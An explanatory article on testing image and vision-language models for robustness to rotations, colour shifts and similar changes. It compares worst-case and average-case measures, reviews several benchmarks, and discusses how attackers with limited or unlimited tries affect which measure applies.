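Most tests of vision-language models apply a fixed list of changes and report the average effect. The widest, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), tests models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 settings. These include rotations and shifts in hue and saturation, most at three strengths. The questions come from MMBench, which tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects.

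Their "worst-case drop" is the largest loss of average accuracy when the same setting is applied to every image, whereas worst-case accuracy uses the worst setting for each image. Suppose that each of ten settings causes new errors on a different 5% of the images. The worst-case drop is 5 points, but searching for the worst setting on each image would lower accuracy by 50 points, because half of the images fail under at least one setting.

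The most harmful changes were not the ones that look worst to people. The table shows average losses on MMBench for nine models.

| Change | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Turning the picture upside down in a mirror (vertical flip) | 10.3 points |
| Inverting all colours | 10.1 points |
| Mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels | 8.1 points |
| Mirroring left and right | 6.9 points |
| Removing all colour | 3.2 points |
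| Swapping the colour channels | 3.2 points |
| Strong reduction in brightness | 1.6 points |

At its highest strength, enlarging the picture by resampling was the most harmful change, lowering scores by 26 to 34 points. Ordinary rotations and hue shifts weren't among the five most harmful changes on MMBench for any of the nine models, at any strength.

Some of these losses may not be errors. The benchmark keeps the original answer after each change, but mirroring an image swaps left and right, and inverting its colours changes the correct answer to a question about colour. Saxena and colleagues don't separate such questions, so the figures for flips and inversion are upper estimates of how often these changes made the models answer wrongly.

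Accuracy fell less on MMMU-Pro, but this has little to do with robustness. Removing the pictures entirely lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. If a model can often guess the answer from the text, changing the picture has little effect on its accuracy. Testers should always run this no-image check before taking a small drop as evidence of robustness.

ColorBench comes closer to a worst-case test because it requires a correct answer for every recoloured version of an image. However, it uses a short fixed list of colours rather than searching over possible colours.

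### Naming a rotated object and noticing the rotation

Recognising a dog in a picture and detecting whether the picture has been rotated are different abilities, and ignoring orientation can make a model better at the first but worse at the second. If a network computed exactly the same numbers for every rotation of a dog, it would recognise the dog at every angle but could not determine which way up it was.

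*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tests models on pairs of pictures. The model must either name the main object, from a list of seven, or decide whether the second picture could be a rotated copy of the first. In half of the rotation questions, the second picture comes from a different original, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The rotations are 90°, 180° and 270°.

| Model | Photographs: naming | Photographs: noticing rotation | Sketches: naming | Sketches: noticing rotation |
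|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 64.6% | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% | 96.5% | 50.4% |

The perfect naming scores are weak evidence that these models can recognise rotated objects, because the models always saw the upright original next to the rotated copy. They could have named the object from the upright picture alone. A fair test of robustness would show only the rotated picture.

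Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50% on the rotation questions because it answered "no" to almost every one, not because it guessed at random. It was right on all the pairs of different pictures and wrong on nearly all the true rotations.

Letters were harder than photographs. With rotations between 10° and 90°, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the rotated letters in Times New Roman and 39% of the handwritten ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79% and 37%. On characters from the Malayalam script, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the share of rotations GPT-5.2 recognised from 34% to 85%, and it still correctly rejected 91% of the non-matching pairs. Part of the weakness therefore lies in how the model interprets the question. Showing it a grid of one character at four angles, an idea from the benchmark RotBench, raised the share to 98% but also led it to accept 28% of the non-matching pairs.

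Most uses depend on naming the object correctly. A shopping app has to recognise a shoe at any angle but needn't report the angle. A robot that must put a bottle down upright has to detect the bottle's orientation, and a model can score highly at naming bottles without being able to do that.

### Photographs that nobody altered

All these tests can be checked against real pictures that already contain the unusual colour or position. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected such pictures for the colour of fruit and vegetables. They combined 37 names with nine colours to make 333 phrases, such as "purple lemon", searched the web for 20 images of each, and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 6,050 images.

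CLIP-RN50, an early version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, had 81.02% accuracy on an ordinary test set and 51.25% on images of the same 37 categories in unusual colours. It often chose a category that matched the colour, such as "lemon" for a yellow aubergine. Prompts that described each category's visual features raised both scores, to 85.63% and 55.09%, but the gap stayed at about 30 points.

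This supports the hue searches in one respect, since the errors also occur on images that no search program has altered. But the two sets differ in more than colour. The web images include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured fruit, and a model may misclassify a drawing whatever its colour. Some labels are also disputable, because a "green lemon" on the web may well be a lime. A cleaner experiment would compare photographs of red and yellow varieties of the same fruit, taken in the same place. The result also covers only one old model, and the 51.25% is an average over a deliberately unusual collection. In a supermarket, where nearly all lemons are yellow, the same model would make far fewer errors caused by colour.

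ImageNet-A is another source of unaltered pictures. It contains 7,500 photographs that people classify correctly about 90% of the time, all selected because ResNet-50 models got them wrong. This selection is also a worst-case search, but over photographs from the web instead of transformations of one photograph. A score on ImageNet-A, like a score from a grid search, therefore doesn't measure how often a model fails in everyday use.

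A worst-case score is still useful for comparing models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary CLIP models and versions tuned to resist pixel attacks. The tuned models did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard ImageNet but worse on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.2%, and on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached, where they averaged 31.6%. Neither test isolates rotation or hue, but as with the image classifiers, robustness to pixel noise didn't make the models more reliable on other difficult pictures, and here it came with lower scores.

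### Matching the test to the conditions of use

To estimate how often a model will fail in use, a tester needs the model's error rate at each setting and the share of pictures taken at that setting. The failure rate is the sum of the products:

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_b P(b)\,e(b)$$

Here *b* is a band of settings, *P*(*b*) is the share of pictures in that band and *e*(*b*) is the model's error rate there. The table applies this to the earlier phone camera example, with invented error rates for a third model.

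| Tilt, in either direction | Share of pictures | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1° | 26.1% | 10% | 2.6 points |
| 1° to 3° | 42.2% | 11% | 4.6 points |
| 3° to 6° | 27.2% | 13% | 3.5 points |
| 6° to 9° | 4.3% | 18% | 0.8 points |
| over 9° | 0.3% | 30% | 0.1 points |

The model fails on 11.6% of pictures, but would fail on 10% if every picture were nearly level, so tilt adds about 1.6 percentage points to the failure rate. Halving the error rate for tilts above 9° would reduce overall failures by only 0.04 points. Cutting the error rate from 11% to 10% for tilts between 1° and 3° would reduce them by ten times as much. A worst-case score over rotations up to 30° would draw attention to the large tilts, where improvement matters least for this camera.

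The shares can come from the device. Phones and drones have motion sensors that record tilt, and a technician can measure a camera's colour error by photographing a chart of known colours under the lamps at the site. If a worst-case range is still necessary, it can sensibly be set to cover nearly all of the recorded settings. For this camera, 9° either way, or three standard deviations, covers 99.7% of pictures. That is close to the 10° that Hsiung and colleagues used, while a range of 30° extends to ten standard deviations.

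The error rates should be measured at each setting across the range, since an average over a wide range can hide sharp drops in accuracy. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hue of whole ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-34's accuracy fell sharply at some angles. These drops matter to a user if they occur at angles close to zero.

Kihara and colleagues also trained a second ResNet-34 to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness but not colour. The ordinary network had 73.9% accuracy on colour pictures and 62.4% on grey ones, while the second had 69.7% and 64.6%. Suppose a security camera records equal numbers of pictures in colour by day and in grey by night. The ordinary network would be slightly more accurate overall, at 68.2% against 67.2%, although it is less robust to losing colour. Using the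 ordinary network by day and the second by night would be best, at 69.3%.

If tilt, hue, saturation, brightness and contrast varied independently, and each were near the end of its range on 5% of pictures, all five would be near the end together on about one picture in 3.2 million. A composite attack may find most of its errors in these rare combinations. But real conditions often change together. At sunset the light becomes both redder and dimmer, so a test that treats the two as independent would greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Sampling complete sets of conditions from real recordings avoids this problem.

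Repeated pictures of the same object can turn a small failure rate into a large one. Suppose a car films a road sign in 30 frames, and each frame has an independent 5% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If a single wrong frame can trigger the brakes, each pass by a sign is close to a worst-of-30 test. If the system acts only on a majority of frames, errors almost never cause a wrong action. In practice, an awkward angle or colour cast tends to last for several frames, so voting helps less than it would if errors were independent.

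When nobody can list the relevant changes in advance, a tester can use images from places that the training data did not cover. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tests methods this way on Camelyon17-WILDS, which contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. Colour varies between hospitals because they stain and scan tissue differently, so images from a new hospital are a realistic sample of that variation. A hue search would miss part of it and would add colours that no laboratory produces. The same thesis extends probabilistic robustness from single images to whole environments. Training minimises a chosen quantile of the loss across hospitals, rather than the average or the worst case. With 20 hospitals and a quantile of 95%, it would minimise the loss that 19 of them stay at or below.

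### When an attacker chooses the change

All these estimates assume that the conditions don't depend on the model's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. If model A fails only between 20° and 22°, an attacker who knows this will hold the picture at 21°, and the model will fail every time. The distribution of tilts among honest users is then irrelevant, and worst-case accuracy is the right measure.

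Which worst-case test applies depends on how an attacker can change the picture. Adding pixel noise usually requires altering the image file or the camera signal. An attacker can turn a sign or change the colour of a lamp without touching the computer, as in the experiment where a tuned spotlight stopped a robot from completing its tasks. A company that checks uploaded pictures has to expect both kinds of change, and combinations of the two. A factory that controls its own cameras may need to consider only changes in the colour of its lamps.

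An attacker who can see the model's outputs can find an error by trying changes at random, without understanding the model. If 2% of the permitted changes fool it on a given picture, random attempts give an even chance of success after about 35 tries and an 87% chance after 100. An ordinary user who submits the same picture once, with one random change, has a 2% chance of seeing an error. Copyright and spam filters face this problem every day because senders can easily try again after a failed upload.

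A limit on attempts makes probabilistic robustness useful again. Suppose a system blocks an account after ten failed tries, and its owner wants an attacker who picks changes at random to succeed on no more than 1% of pictures. If at most 0.1% of the changes fool the model on each picture, ten tries succeed at most about 1% of the time. To check this on one picture with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 random draws without an error. The limit doesn't protect against an attacker with a copy of the model, who can search offline and then needs only one try on the system. To guard against that attacker, the owner needs a strong worst-case search or, where a method exists for the model and the transformation, a certificate.

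The worst case can also be the right measure when there is no attacker. If an error could kill someone and nobody knows how often the dangerous rotation or colour shift occurs, an average score depends on a guess about that frequency. The tested range still has to be one that the equipment can reach. A camera bolted to a wall can't tilt by 30°, so its test should leave out that angle even if the model fails there.
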